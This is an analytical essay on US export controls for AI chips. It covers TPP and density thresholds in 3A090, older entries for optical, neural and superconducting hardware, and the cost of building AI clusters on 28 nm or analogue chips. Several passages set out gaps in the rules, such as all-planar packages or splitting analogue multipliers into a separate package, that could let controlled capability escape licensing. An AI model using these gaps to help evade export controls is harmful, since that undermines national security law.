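The best argument for using the transistor count is that a dishonest customer can do little to falsify it, since the foundry knows the process and can measure the die. To check a claim about TPP, the foundry would have to work out from the layout how many multipliers the chip has, what formats they support and how fast they run, or test the finished chip with software that the customer supplies.

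The transistor limit also caps how much performance a false datasheet can hide. A package with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900 at the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, or about 6,700 at Groq's. Without the limit, a false datasheet for a full-sized H100 would have hidden a TPP of 15,800. The limit therefore lets some controlled chips through but keeps out the most powerful ones, at least among known designs. The maximum TPP under the limit can rise as designs improve. The ratio roughly doubled from the A100 to the H100, although Nvidia's later B200, at about 170 TPP per billion transistors, did not improve on it. The 40 billion limit would raise the maximum by another third for packages without high-bandwidth memory.

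A lower limit would catch more AI chips, but a limit of 8 billion transistors would also catch almost every recent high-end phone processor. False alarms cause little trouble when the designer is Apple or Nvidia, because the foundry can use the datasheet. They mainly burden designers without approved or authorized status, and the November 2026 rule increased that burden by reducing those designers' options in countries that face a licence requirement. BIS could catch more AI chips with fewer false alarms by asking foundries to look for large arrays of identical multipliers in the layouts of medium-sized chips. Foundries would then need access to the customer's design, which the transistor count was supposed to make unnecessary in most cases.

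This defence assumes that the transistors do the computing. In a photonic processor, light may do most of the multiplication while transistors handle control, memory and conversion between light and electronic signals. The count covers only those supporting circuits if the electronic die uses an advanced process, and it is zero if the die uses planar 28 nm silicon. A superconducting circuit has no transistors, so its correct count is zero, and the foundry could verify that without learning how fast the processor runs.

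## Controls that do not depend on the manufacturing process

A device outside the node and transistor-count tests can still need a US licence. BIS controls finished AI chips by their speed, and some much older entries on the control list name optical, neural and superconducting hardware. BIS can also restrict sales to a particular buyer or for a particular use, whatever the technology.

### How 3A090 measures performance

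The main test in 3A090 is a chip's TPP, which BIS (2025) calculates as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Running a neural network consists mostly of these computations. The factor of 2 follows the industry's convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so the speed on a datasheet usually includes it already. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication, so it is 16 for a chip that multiplies 4-bit numbers by 16-bit numbers.

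A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has 300 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 300 × 8, or 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has the same TPP. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the one with the highest TPP counts. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip many zeros, but BIS uses the speed for dense matrices. A chip advertised at 1,200 trillion sparse 8-bit operations per second may therefore have a TPP of only 4,800.

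The entry combines TPP with performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of "applicable die area", in four ways.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips in any of these groups need a licence for export to China. The density test makes it harder for a buyer to replace one controlled chip with several smaller ones that are just as efficient. Nvidia's H20 shows how close to these limits a designer can get. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, which keeps it out of b.1, and its density of about 2.9 keeps it out of b.2.

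A planar 28 nm chip with a TPP of 4,800 falls under a.1, as does a 3 nm chip with the same TPP. The transistors' shape matters only below 4,800, where the density test applies. Even there, it matters only for chips designed or marketed for data centres, because the entry exempts other chips below that level.

### A planar chip with a TPP of 2,000

"Applicable die area" includes the area of logic dies made on "a process node that uses a non-planar transistor architecture". In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), BIS told companies to leave out planar chiplets (small dies designed to share a package with others), although the word "includes" might leave room for other dies. Companies must count the whole area of each non-planar logic die, including any memory built into it, and every level of a stack of logic dies.

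Leaving planar silicon out of the area calculation prevents an easy form of evasion. Suppose a 300 mm² die made at 7 nm has a TPP of 2,000. Its density is 6.7, so it falls under a.2. If planar area counted, the designer could mount the die on an 800 mm² planar base, which would lower the density to 1.8 and take the chip outside the entry without changing its performance.

The definition breaks down if all the logic in the package is planar. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a single planar die of 500 mm² has an applicable die area of zero, and dividing by zero gives no answer. There are three ways to handle this:

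- The chip has no performance density, so it cannot meet a minimum density and is outside 3A090.
- The density counts as infinitely large, so the chip falls under a.2. This follows the trend of the formula, since a package with the same TPP and a non-planar logic die of only 10 mm² would have a density of 200.
- The physical area replaces the missing one. The density is then 4.0, and the chip falls under b.2.

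Using the physical area is the hardest reading to defend, because it contradicts the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) instruction to leave planar dies out. Treating the density as infinite would put a slow planar chip in the stricter tier, which is odd for a test meant to find efficient chips. The most natural reading is therefore that the entry does not cover the chip. This reading also fits BIS's October 2023 statement that it had not intended its 2022 controls to affect older-generation chips in China.

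None of the published answers covers an all-planar package. BIS wrote that it knew of no single logic die with more than one kind of transistor, and invited companies to send examples. The answers are not binding, as Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) points out, so a company that wants to rely on one should confirm it with BIS through an advisory opinion or a licence application.

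If the natural reading is right, a planar data-centre chip needs no licence under 3A090 until its TPP reaches 4,800. About 2,500 chips just below that level would together have a TPP of 12 million, the amount that BIS treats as significant at an overseas data centre.

The same reading leaves a gap in the control on high-bandwidth memory. 3A090.c restricts memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package or stack. BIS exempts memory that shares a package with a processor if processing is the package's main function. A planar processor with a TPP of 2,000 and several stacks of this memory could then be outside every part of the entry, even though a buyer in China would need a licence for the same stacks on their own.

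### Digital processing units

3A090.a and 3A090.b apply to "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" that meet the thresholds. BIS does not define a digital processing unit. According to a note, the entry includes graphics processors, neural processors, programmable chips and in-memory processors, among others.

An in-memory processor does arithmetic where it stores the data, which saves the energy of moving the data. Some designs use ordinary digital logic next to the memory cells, and the entry clearly covers those. Analogue designs store each weight as an electrical conductance and apply each input as a voltage, so the current through a cell is the product of the two. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, and a converter turns the total into a digital number. The multiplication and most of the addition happen without any digital logic.

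The October 2022 version of 3A090 had a separate paragraph for analogue and multi-level computing units, and companies had to multiply these units' speed in trillions of operations per second by 8. The notes gave photonic and memristor-based units as examples. That version covered only devices with a fast connection to other chips, but it left little doubt that an analogue device could qualify.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the paragraph in the October 2023 rewrite. Companies had complained that the calculation was unclear, and BIS considered writing a guide to it before deciding to simplify the entry instead. BIS therefore probably did not intend to release analogue chips from control. But exporters have to apply the current wording, which uses the word "digital" and no longer has a separate provision for anything else.

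Whether the entry covers a chip with both analogue and digital circuits depends on how its wording is read. Almost every analogue accelerator also has digital circuits to schedule work and handle data. If the entry requires only that a chip contain a digital processing unit, those circuits meet that requirement. The analogue multipliers then count towards TPP too, because the formula adds up performance over "all processing units on the integrated circuit" and doesn't specify digital ones. But if the digital units must reach the threshold on their own, the entry doesn't cover a chip whose digital part is slow, however fast its analogue part is.

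The broader interpretation fits the TPP formula and the reference to in-memory processors better, while the narrower one gives more weight to the word "digital" and to the removal of the 2022 paragraph. A company could strengthen its case for the narrower interpretation by putting the analogue or optical multiplier in one package and the digital circuits in another, because the multiplier's package would then contain no digital processing unit. Superconducting logic is digital, and 3A090.a.1 doesn't mention transistors, so a superconducting chip with a TPP of 4,800 would fall under the entry under either interpretation.

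### The bit length of an analogue multiplication

Even if analogue units count, their TPP is hard to calculate. An analogue signal has no bit length, so the exporter has to choose a substitute, such as the resolution of the converters that feed numbers into the multiplier, the number of levels at which the device stores its weights, or the precision that remains after noise.

Take a hypothetical chip with five optical or analogue arrays, each of which performs 256 × 256 multiply-accumulates a billion times per second. Together they perform about 328 trillion per second, or 655 trillion operations by the industry's count. The TPP then depends on the bit length:

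| Basis for the bit length | Bits | TPP | Reaches 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of the input converters | 8 | 5,243 | Yes |
| Levels at which the device stores weights | 6 | 3,932 | No |
| Precision after noise | 4 | 2,621 | No |

BIS sets the bit length by the largest input to the multiplication, which supports the 8-bit figure here. The manufacturer could argue that the converters are outside the multiplier and that the multiplier's true input is a voltage or a beam of light. Under the 2022 wording, the result would have been 5,243 at any precision, because the factor of 8 was fixed.

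The peak rate is uncertain too. BIS asks for the maximum that is "theoretically possible", but it also tells exporters to assume the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. Light can pass through an optical array far faster than the converters can supply new numbers, so the same chip would have a higher TPP if its manufacturer advertised the speed of the optics rather than that of the whole chip.

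### Older entries for unusual hardware

In 2001, long before BIS created 3A090, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Control List* included several kinds of unconventional chip, such as optical integrated circuits and neural network chips. These entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on a list of military and dual-use goods. Its members include Japan, the Netherlands and Russia, but not China. Each member puts the list into its own law. In 2015, for example, BIS revised 42 entries and added another to match the group's changes.

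| Entry | What it lists | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3A001.a.3 | Microprocessors made from compound semiconductors | Clock above 40 MHz |
| 3A001.a.6 | Optical and electro-optical chips for signal processing | Internal laser, light detector and waveguides |
| 3A001.a.9 | Neural network integrated circuits | None |
| 3A001.a.11 | Other digital chips made from compound semiconductors | More than 3,000 gates, or switching above 1.2 GHz |
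| 3A001.d | Superconducting circuits | For digital gates, delay × power below 10⁻¹⁴ joules |
| 4A004 | Systolic array, neural and optical computers | None |
| 3E003 | Technology for developing or producing superconductive electronic devices, among others | None |

Everything in the table needs a licence for export to China on national security grounds. BIS decides each application largely on the risk that the item will help China's military. Other members also control these items, although each government decides on licences itself. A Chinese buyer therefore may not be able to avoid the control by ordering from Japan or Germany, as it sometimes can when the United States acts alone.

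Some of the limits are very low by current standards. Compound semiconductors combine elements such as gallium and arsenic, and can switch faster than silicon. A digital chip made from one needs a licence if it has more than 3,000 gates, while a modern silicon processor has billions of transistors. The superconducting limit is also easy to meet. It is set on delay multiplied by power, which is an energy, and a typical Josephson junction uses around 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each time it switches, about 50,000 times less than the limit. A real gate uses several junctions and loses more energy elsewhere, but it would still fall well within 3A001.d. The entry therefore covers superconducting processors even if they are too slow for 3A090.

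3E003 covers know-how, such as a recipe for manufacturing superconducting circuits, so sending the recipe to China needs a licence even if no chip leaves the United States. It also covers technology for making wafers of silicon on silicon dioxide, the starting material for the FD-SOI chips that fit poorly into the definition of an advanced node. In September 2024, BIS (2024) added entries for quantum and cryogenic equipment.

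The optical and neural entries are less useful than their names suggest. An "optical computer" must use light to represent data, and its logic elements must be "based on directly coupled optical devices". A machine that multiplies with light but converts the results back to electronic signals after each step may not qualify. 3A001.a.6 covers only chips with an internal laser, so a chip that uses an external laser falls outside it.

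Under the regulations, a "neural computer" must be able to change the weights and number of its connections in hardware, based on earlier data. An ordinary AI chip stores its weights in memory as numbers, so it does not fit this definition well. It is not a "systolic array computer" either, because the regulations define that as a computer whose user can control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates. Engineers use the term differently, for the grid of multipliers in Google's AI processors.

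The export rules do not define "neural network integrated circuits", the phrase used in 3A001.a.9. BIS clearly does not apply it to every chip that runs a neural network, although read literally it could cover the neural processor in almost any new phone. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes another entry, 3A991.p, which from October 2022 placed only light restrictions on otherwise unlisted chips with a speed of at least 8 trillion operations per second. BIS would have had little need for that entry, or for naming neural processors in 3A090, if 3A001.a.9 already covered all these chips. The phrase might still apply to a chip that physically imitates neurons, but an exporter would have to ask BIS to be sure.

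### Restrictions on buyers and uses

A product in none of these entries can still need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it. Suppliers need a licence for any item subject to the EAR if they know it will help China develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles, or if it is for a military intelligence agency. A separate rule on ordinary military users in China applies to a list of otherwise lightly controlled goods, including the chips in 3A991. These rules cover unusual technologies well, but a supplier has to know about the use, and a Chinese laboratory that wants a photonic processor for weapons research is unlikely to disclose it.

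Section 744.23, besides its rules for factories, restricts chips and computers for Chinese supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit floating-point operations per second, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within a space of about 1,180 cubic metres. This control adds up performance over a whole system and does not depend on the process node. But AI models can run at 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, so a large cluster of specialised chips might have little or no performance under this definition. Entry 4A003 has a similar limitation because its formula also counts 64-bit arithmetic, although BIS noted that it measures many chips together, whereas 3A090 measures one at a time.

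The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres counts operations of 16 bits or fewer. BIS (2026) described it as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Because the rule follows those controls, it can miss unconventional hardware. Morrison Foerster report that the new licence requirement covers items in 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and in related entries. The rule would therefore not cover a data centre full of processors outside those entries, however much computing it sold to Chinese companies.

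The Entity List is much broader because, for Huawei and some other listed companies, the foreign direct product rules have no minimum speed or node limit. A foundry in Taiwan that uses American machines needs a licence to make even a planar 28 nm chip for Huawei. This is the strongest US control on mature-node AI chips made abroad, but it depends on BIS listing the right company in time, which it did not do with Sophgo.

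BIS can also send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement on a particular product or customer. In August 2022, about six weeks before the first rule on AI chips, it told Nvidia that the A100 and H100 needed a licence for China. A 2025 letter covered the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside 3A090. In January 2025, BIS added a similar power to its rules on foreign-made items. An official can notify a company orally that such items need a licence, as long as a signed notice follows within two working days.

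A letter is probably the quickest way to control a new kind of processor, because BIS does not have to decide what "digital" means or how to count bits in an optical signal. But BIS has to know that the product exists and show that it is under US jurisdiction. The requirement also binds only the companies that receive the letter. The new power covers a foreign-made product only if it already meets one of the foreign direct product rules.

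In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers in guidance that they may need a licence if they know that their chips will train AI models for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. US citizens and companies that provide services for such training may also need one. These rules cover more than 3A090 chips, so in principle they also apply to training on optical or mature-node hardware. But they do not apply to training a commercial chatbot for a Chinese company if the chatbot has no connection to weapons or military intelligence.

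The other guidance concerned Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. BIS warned that Chinese companies had probably designed or made these chips in violation of US rules, so anyone who bought or used them without permission risked a penalty. The warning depends on the chips' performance and on a probable violation during production. BIS would have no comparable basis for a warning about a slower planar chip that a Chinese company made lawfully, with no listed company involved.

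### Finished chips and their production

Controls on finished chips work when a supplier has to send the chip to China. An exporter can classify the chip, customs officers can inspect it, and a laboratory can measure its speed. A January 2026 rule eased the policy on chips such as Nvidia's H200, but it requires an independent American laboratory to test samples before export (Federal Register, 2026). It also caps shipments of each product to China at half the amount sold for use in the United States. BIS can set these conditions because each sale needs a licence.

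These controls work poorly if a Chinese company designs a processor, a Chinese foundry makes it, and a Chinese data centre installs it. BIS may still claim authority over the chip, as it did over Huawei's processors, if the foundry used American machines. That can discourage foreign buyers, but US officials cannot stop a delivery within China. Adding "analogue" back to 3A090 would therefore do very little about a photonic processor from Shanghai, though it would help with one from California or Taiwan.

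The production controls are meant to cover this case by restricting what the factory needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its list controls target "key gateway items", which Chinese companies need but China does not make. High-bandwidth memory has been one such item, and a Chinese designer may want it for a processor made on any node. Restricting it will become less effective as Chinese memory makers learn to produce it. For logic chips, the main gateway items are the machines and services for advanced factories.

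A commenter on the 2022 rule argued that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, on which US controls have limited effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. This reply again assumes that the most demanding computation requires the newest silicon chips. If a Chinese factory could meet part of that demand with mature-node or photonic processors, the performance limits in 3A090 would not stop it, and it could still buy many of the machines it needed.

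## AI chips made on mature silicon processes

In 2015, Google began running neural networks in its data centres on a chip it had designed itself, made on a planar 28 nm process. None of the node, architecture or transistor-count tests would apply to that chip if a customer ordered it today. Google's engineers measured its performance on real services and published the results, so it is a good guide to what 28 nm silicon can do for AI.

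### Google's first TPU

The core of the first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a grid of 256 × 256 units. In every cycle, each unit multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the result to a running total. At 700 million cycles per second, the grid can perform up to 92 trillion operations per second. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the chip's rated power is 75 watts and that its die is no more than half the size of a 662 mm² Intel processor.

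The TPU's TPP is 92 × 8, or 736. If a designer enlarged the die from 331 mm² to 858 mm², the most that one lithography exposure can cover, and scaled up everything on it in proportion, the chip would perform 238 trillion operations per second and have a TPP of about 1,900.

The table compares both versions with one GPU from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. The rack's totals come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and the GPU's 8-bit speed is twice the 16-bit speed given there. The GPU's power is the research group Epoch AI's round figure for a single AI chip.

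| | First TPU | Enlarged TPU | GB200 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 28 nm | 28 nm | 4 nm class |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillion) | 92 | 238 | 5,000 |
| TPP | 736 | 1,900 | 40,000 |
| Chip power (watts) | 75 | 194 | About 1,000 |
| 8-bit operations per second per watt (trillion) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 34 | 88 | 8,000 |

The GPU does about four times as many operations per watt, a smaller lead than one might expect after a decade of newer processes. The TPU is this efficient because it is highly specialized, with no floating-point hardware and only 2 percent of its die used for control circuits. The GPU has a larger lead in speed per unit of area. It consists of two dies, each near the largest size a lithography machine can expose at once, and each die is about ten times as fast as the enlarged TPU.

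Google's engineers thought that more development time might have raised the clock speed by 50 percent, which would take the enlarged chip's TPP to about 2,900. The multiplier grid fills only a quarter of the die. If it also filled half, the TPP would be about 5,700. A single 28 nm die could therefore, in theory, pass the 4,800 threshold in 3A090, although it would have less room to store data and would run much hotter.

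The TPU's main weakness is its slow memory. Google's six test workloads averaged 21.4 trillion operations per second, less than a quarter of the peak, because most of them were limited by how fast the chip could read weights. Language models make this worse, because a chip has to read all the weights the model uses for a token to generate that token for one user. If a model uses 8 billion 8-bit weights per token, the original TPU could generate about four tokens per second, and the GB200 GPU about 1,000. A chip can serve many users each time it reads the weights, but that doesn't make each user's answer arrive any faster.

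This weakness has little to do with the 28 nm process. Google designed and deployed the chip in 15 months and used ordinary memory to save time. Its engineers estimated that the graphics memory of the period would have tripled the chip's speed. In 2015, AMD sold a 28 nm graphics processor with high-bandwidth memory that delivered 512 gigabytes per second. A Chinese designer could also pair a 28 nm chip with high-bandwidth memory, but would have to find that memory in China or get a licence to import it.

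### Matching a cluster of 100,000 GPUs

A cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs has a combined TPP of 4 billion and, at 145 kilowatts per rack, draws about 200 megawatts. Matching that TPP would take 2.1 million enlarged TPUs, which alone would draw about 410 megawatts. In Nvidia's rack, the other equipment uses about as much power as the GPUs. If that were also true of the 28 nm TPU cluster, it would need about 800 megawatts, four times as much as the GB200 cluster.

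This estimate is for inference (running a trained model). It assumes the model uses 8-bit integers, both clusters spend the same share of their time computing, and the 28 nm chips have memory like AMD's. With the TPU's own slow memory, matching the GPUs' total bandwidth would take about 9 million chips.

The silicon itself would be cheap. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of this size. If two-thirds of them worked, the cluster would need about 52,000 wafers, which a large factory can process in a month or two. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists a rumoured price of $3,000 for a 28 nm wafer. At that price, the dies would cost roughly $160 million.

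By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that buyers of AI chips got about 1.4 units of TPP per dollar at the end of 2025, so the GPUs would cost about $2.9 billion. The buyer of the 28 nm cluster could spend almost $1,300 per chip on memory, packaging, boards and networking before the cluster cost as much as the GPUs. The extra 600 megawatts would cost about $370 million a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Inference on 28 nm chips therefore looks wasteful, but a large company or government could afford it.

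Training is much harder than inference on such chips. Google bought GPUs for training and used the TPU only for inference. Developers usually train models with floating-point numbers of about 16 bits, and a 16-bit floating-point multiplication can take six times as much area and energy as an 8-bit integer one. With 16-bit floating-point multipliers, the enlarged TPU would perform about 40 trillion operations per second. Matching the 16-bit speed of the 100,000 GPUs would take 6.3 million of these chips and, with the same allowance for other equipment, about 2.4 gigawatts, twelve times the power of the GPU cluster.

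Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that 6.3 million chips can work on one model as smoothly as 100,000 can. Dividing a model among 63 times as many chips sends far more of its data over the wires between them. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), representing a bit on wires between chips takes several orders of magnitude more energy than representing it inside a chip.

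Few 28 nm training chips exist to check this against. Nvidia's K80, which many researchers used in 2015, had a TPP of about 90 per die at 150 watts in Google's servers, so it delivered far less performance per watt than the hypothetical chip. Intel developed a specialised 28 nm training chip, Lake Crest, but moved to a 16 nm successor before selling it widely.

### The 2020 cost model and later estimates

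The usual argument that old nodes are uneconomic comes from *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They estimated what foundries charge per wafer on each process from 90 nm to 5 nm, and worked out the price of chips with equivalent computing power. They then added the costs of design, packaging and electricity, assuming that a chip runs for three years. The report concludes that older AI chips cost at least ten times as much overall as "state-of-the-art" ones, which it defines as 16 nm and below. This is close to the line that BIS adopted two years later.

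Most of the cost penalty for using an older node comes from electricity. In the model, the silicon for one large chip costs only modestly more at 16/12 nm ($331) than at 5 nm ($238), but the older chip uses more energy for each calculation. The report's widely repeated figure is that leading-node chips are 33 times as cost-effective as trailing-node ones. A 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu still cites it, although Buteau, who summarised the paper, warned against treating it as a stable law. The model covers nodes as old as 90 nm, so the penalty for a 28 nm chip should be well below 33 times.

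Jones (2020) soon criticized the wafer prices in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, finding them too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by an order of magnitude. Correcting those errors would make old nodes look slightly worse. Leading-edge prices have since risen. TSMC told customers in 2026 that it would raise prices for every process at 7 nm and below, according to Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*.

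Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm, but *Defying Moore*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that it halved between 12 nm and 3 nm. If Tom's Hardware is right, almost the only reasons to use newer nodes are lower energy use and higher transistor density.

*Defying Moore* is the most serious challenge to the idea that AI needs the newest node. It divides a model's running time into work limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays, and calculates how much each part gains from a newer process:

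speed-up = 1 ÷ (bandwidth share ÷ bandwidth gain + arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic gain + delay share ÷ delay gain)

Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because a designer can attach the same memory to either chip. For a language model, memory bandwidth accounts for 26 percent of the running time, arithmetic for 64 percent and delays for 10 percent, so the model runs at most 2.9 times as fast on the 3 nm chip. Even infinitely fast arithmetic could not raise this speedup above 3.8 times, because the chip would still spend the same time reading memory.

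The article also reports simulations of two specialised 12 nm chips. The smaller one beats Nvidia's 7 nm A100 by a factor of 2.5 at inference and 2.2 at training. The larger one beats the 5 nm-class H100 by factors of 1.4 and 1.1, but is slower at training BERT, the language model in the test. Nobody has built either chip. The smaller design assumes about four times as much 16-bit arithmetic per square millimetre as Nvidia got from its own 12 nm chip, the V100, so the results depend on a large design improvement that may not be achievable in a manufactured chip. The comparison also covers only single chips and doesn't account for connecting thousands of them.

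Some evidence supports the claim that design matters more than the node. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, a 16 nm chip from 2016. According to figures in *Defying Moore*, a 5 nm transistor costs slightly less than half as much as a 16 nm one and uses a third of the power. The rest of the gain must come from other changes, such as shorter number formats and hardware built for multiplying matrices. Some of these would also help a 28 nm chip, though higher transistor density helped Nvidia fit so much of that hardware on a die.

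All of this evidence concerns chips inside the controlled range, which includes 12 nm. The tables in *Defying Moore* cover no process older than 16 nm. For 28 nm, the TPU is still better evidence than any cost model.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei has shown that a company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C processors so that each can exchange data directly with any other. It performs 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, and has about twice the memory bandwidth. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, Huawei uses five times as many chips, each a third as fast. The system draws about four times as much power, or 2.3 to 2.5 times as much per operation.

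The system also works well in practice, at least for inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes running DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, on it. Each processor handled 6,688 prompt tokens per second or generated 1,943 answer tokens per second. Relative to the chips' peak speed, this was better than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. Most of the researchers work for Huawei, and they tuned the software to the hardware, so some of that lead may be due to their effort. With 8-bit integers, the model's accuracy was close to the original's on 16 benchmarks, which supports the 8-bit assumption in the TPU estimate.

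But the Ascend 910C is a 7 nm-class chip, well inside the controlled range, and performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The enlarged TPU with floating-point multipliers would perform 40 trillion. Matching one CloudMatrix would take about 7,500 of these TPUs, almost 20 times as many chips as Huawei connected. The TPUs alone would draw about 1.5 megawatts, while the whole CloudMatrix draws 0.56.

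Memory matters just as much. Each Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so a few of them can hold a very large model. The first TPU had 8 gigabytes, and storing DeepSeek-R1's weights would take about 80 of them. CloudMatrix shows that a buyer with enough electricity can use 7 nm chips instead of 4 nm ones. Moving to 28 nm is a much larger step back, and Huawei has not used 28 nm chips for this system, even though it has a strong reason to avoid depending on scarce 7 nm production.

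### Computing inside the memory

An analogue in-memory processor stores its weights as conductances, which measure how easily current flows, and uses electric currents to multiply and add without moving the weights. Conductance can't be negative, so designers often store a weight as the difference between two cells' conductances. Converters at the edges of each array translate digital inputs into analogue signals and the results back into digital form. An array of 256 × 256 cells does as many multiplications in one step as the first TPU's grid does in one cycle, although a step can take about a hundred times as long as a cycle.

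This approach suits mature processes. The cells can be flash memory or materials whose resistance changes, both of which are hard to shrink, and the converters gain much less from smaller transistors than digital logic does. The drawback is limited precision, because cells drift and vary and wires add noise. Each extra bit of precision makes the converters larger and use more energy, and on many chips they use more than the arrays.

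The table gives the measured accuracy of two research chips on CIFAR-10, a standard test that uses small pictures in ten categories. For a commercial chip, it gives the speed its manufacturer reports.

| Chip | Process | Arrays | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRRAM (2022), resistive memory | 130 nm | 48 of 256 × 256 | 4-bit weights | 85.7% on CIFAR-10 |
| Mythic M1076, flash memory | 40 nm | 76 tiles | 8 bits | 25 trillion operations per second at 3 to 4 watts |
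| IBM research chip (2023), phase-change memory | 14 nm | 64 of 256 × 256 | 8-bit inputs and outputs | 92.8% on CIFAR-10; 63 trillion operations per second |

Mythic's chip is several times as efficient as the first TPU, even though it's made on an older process. It's aimed at devices such as cameras, and its main limit for larger uses is that it holds only about 80 million weights. A model with 8 billion weights would need 100 chips, and DeepSeek-R1 would need more than 8,000. Most of those would be idle at any moment, because DeepSeek-R1 uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

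Language models also multiply numbers that change with every token, such as the stored record of the conversation so far. Writing these numbers into flash or resistive cells is slow and wears out the cells, so a digital processor has to do these multiplications. Analogue arrays are poorly suited to training for the same reason, since the weights change at every step.

Peking University's resistive-memory chip attracted much more attention than any of these. Peking University (2025) reported that, with future improvements, the chip could calculate 1,000 times as fast as an H100. It solves matrix equations, finding an unknown input from a known matrix and result. An analogue circuit first finds a rough answer. Other arrays then multiply this answer by the matrix to find the remaining error, splitting each number across several cells for precision. The first circuit uses this error to calculate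 a correction, and the process repeats.

*Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports solving equations with 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision, using cells that store only 3 bits. This is a real advance on low precision, the main weakness of analogue computing. But it is weak evidence of AI capacity, because the speed equivalent to 1,000 H100s is a projection and the matrices were tiny. Solving matrix equations is also useful for tasks like separating radio signals, but is almost no part of running a language model. Another group has built a similar solver for controlling robots, with a single 32 × 32 array on a 180 nm process.

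### Mature logic bonded to memory

Another way to reduce the time and energy spent moving data is to put ordinary digital logic directly against the memory. Manufacturers can do this with hybrid bonding. They polish two dies or wafers until they are extremely flat, press them together so that their insulating surfaces stick, and heat them until the copper pads set into those surfaces expand and join. The pads can be 10 micrometres apart or less, compared with about 40 for the solder bumps in conventional stacks, so at least 16 times as many fit in the same area.

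With so many connections, total bandwidth can be high even if each connection is slow. At a spacing of 10 micrometres, a square millimetre holds 10,000 pads. If one in ten carried a billion bits per second, an 800 mm² die would receive 100 terabytes per second, more than ten times the GB200 GPU's bandwidth. The processor would need enough arithmetic throughput to use that much data, and its heat would make the memory lose its contents faster.

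In late 2025, Wei Shaojun, a vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed a chip of this kind that would bond 14 nm logic to 18 nm DRAM. According to TrendForce (2025), Wei argued that it could approach the performance of Nvidia's 4 nm chips with an entirely Chinese supply chain. The claimed speed was 120 trillion operations per second, according to 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon*. That is about 5 percent of a GB200 GPU's 16-bit speed, so the comparison with Nvidia's 4 nm chips makes sense only for workloads limited by memory or for performance per watt.

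Geopolitechs reported that Wei also suggested using the technology for a supercomputer that performs 10²¹ operations per second. That would take more than 8 million chips, each performing 120 trillion operations per second.

Tom's Hardware called the design hypothetical and found no evidence that anyone had built it. The stacked chips that manufacturers described in 2026 are mostly new kinds of memory. TechInsights' *The 4F² Breakthrough* (2026) reports that memory makers are turning to hybrid bonding for future DRAM. According to SemiAnalysis, SK Hynix uses TSMC's 12 nm process for the base dies of its latest high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung uses its own 4 nm process. Those stacks therefore do not rely on mature logic.

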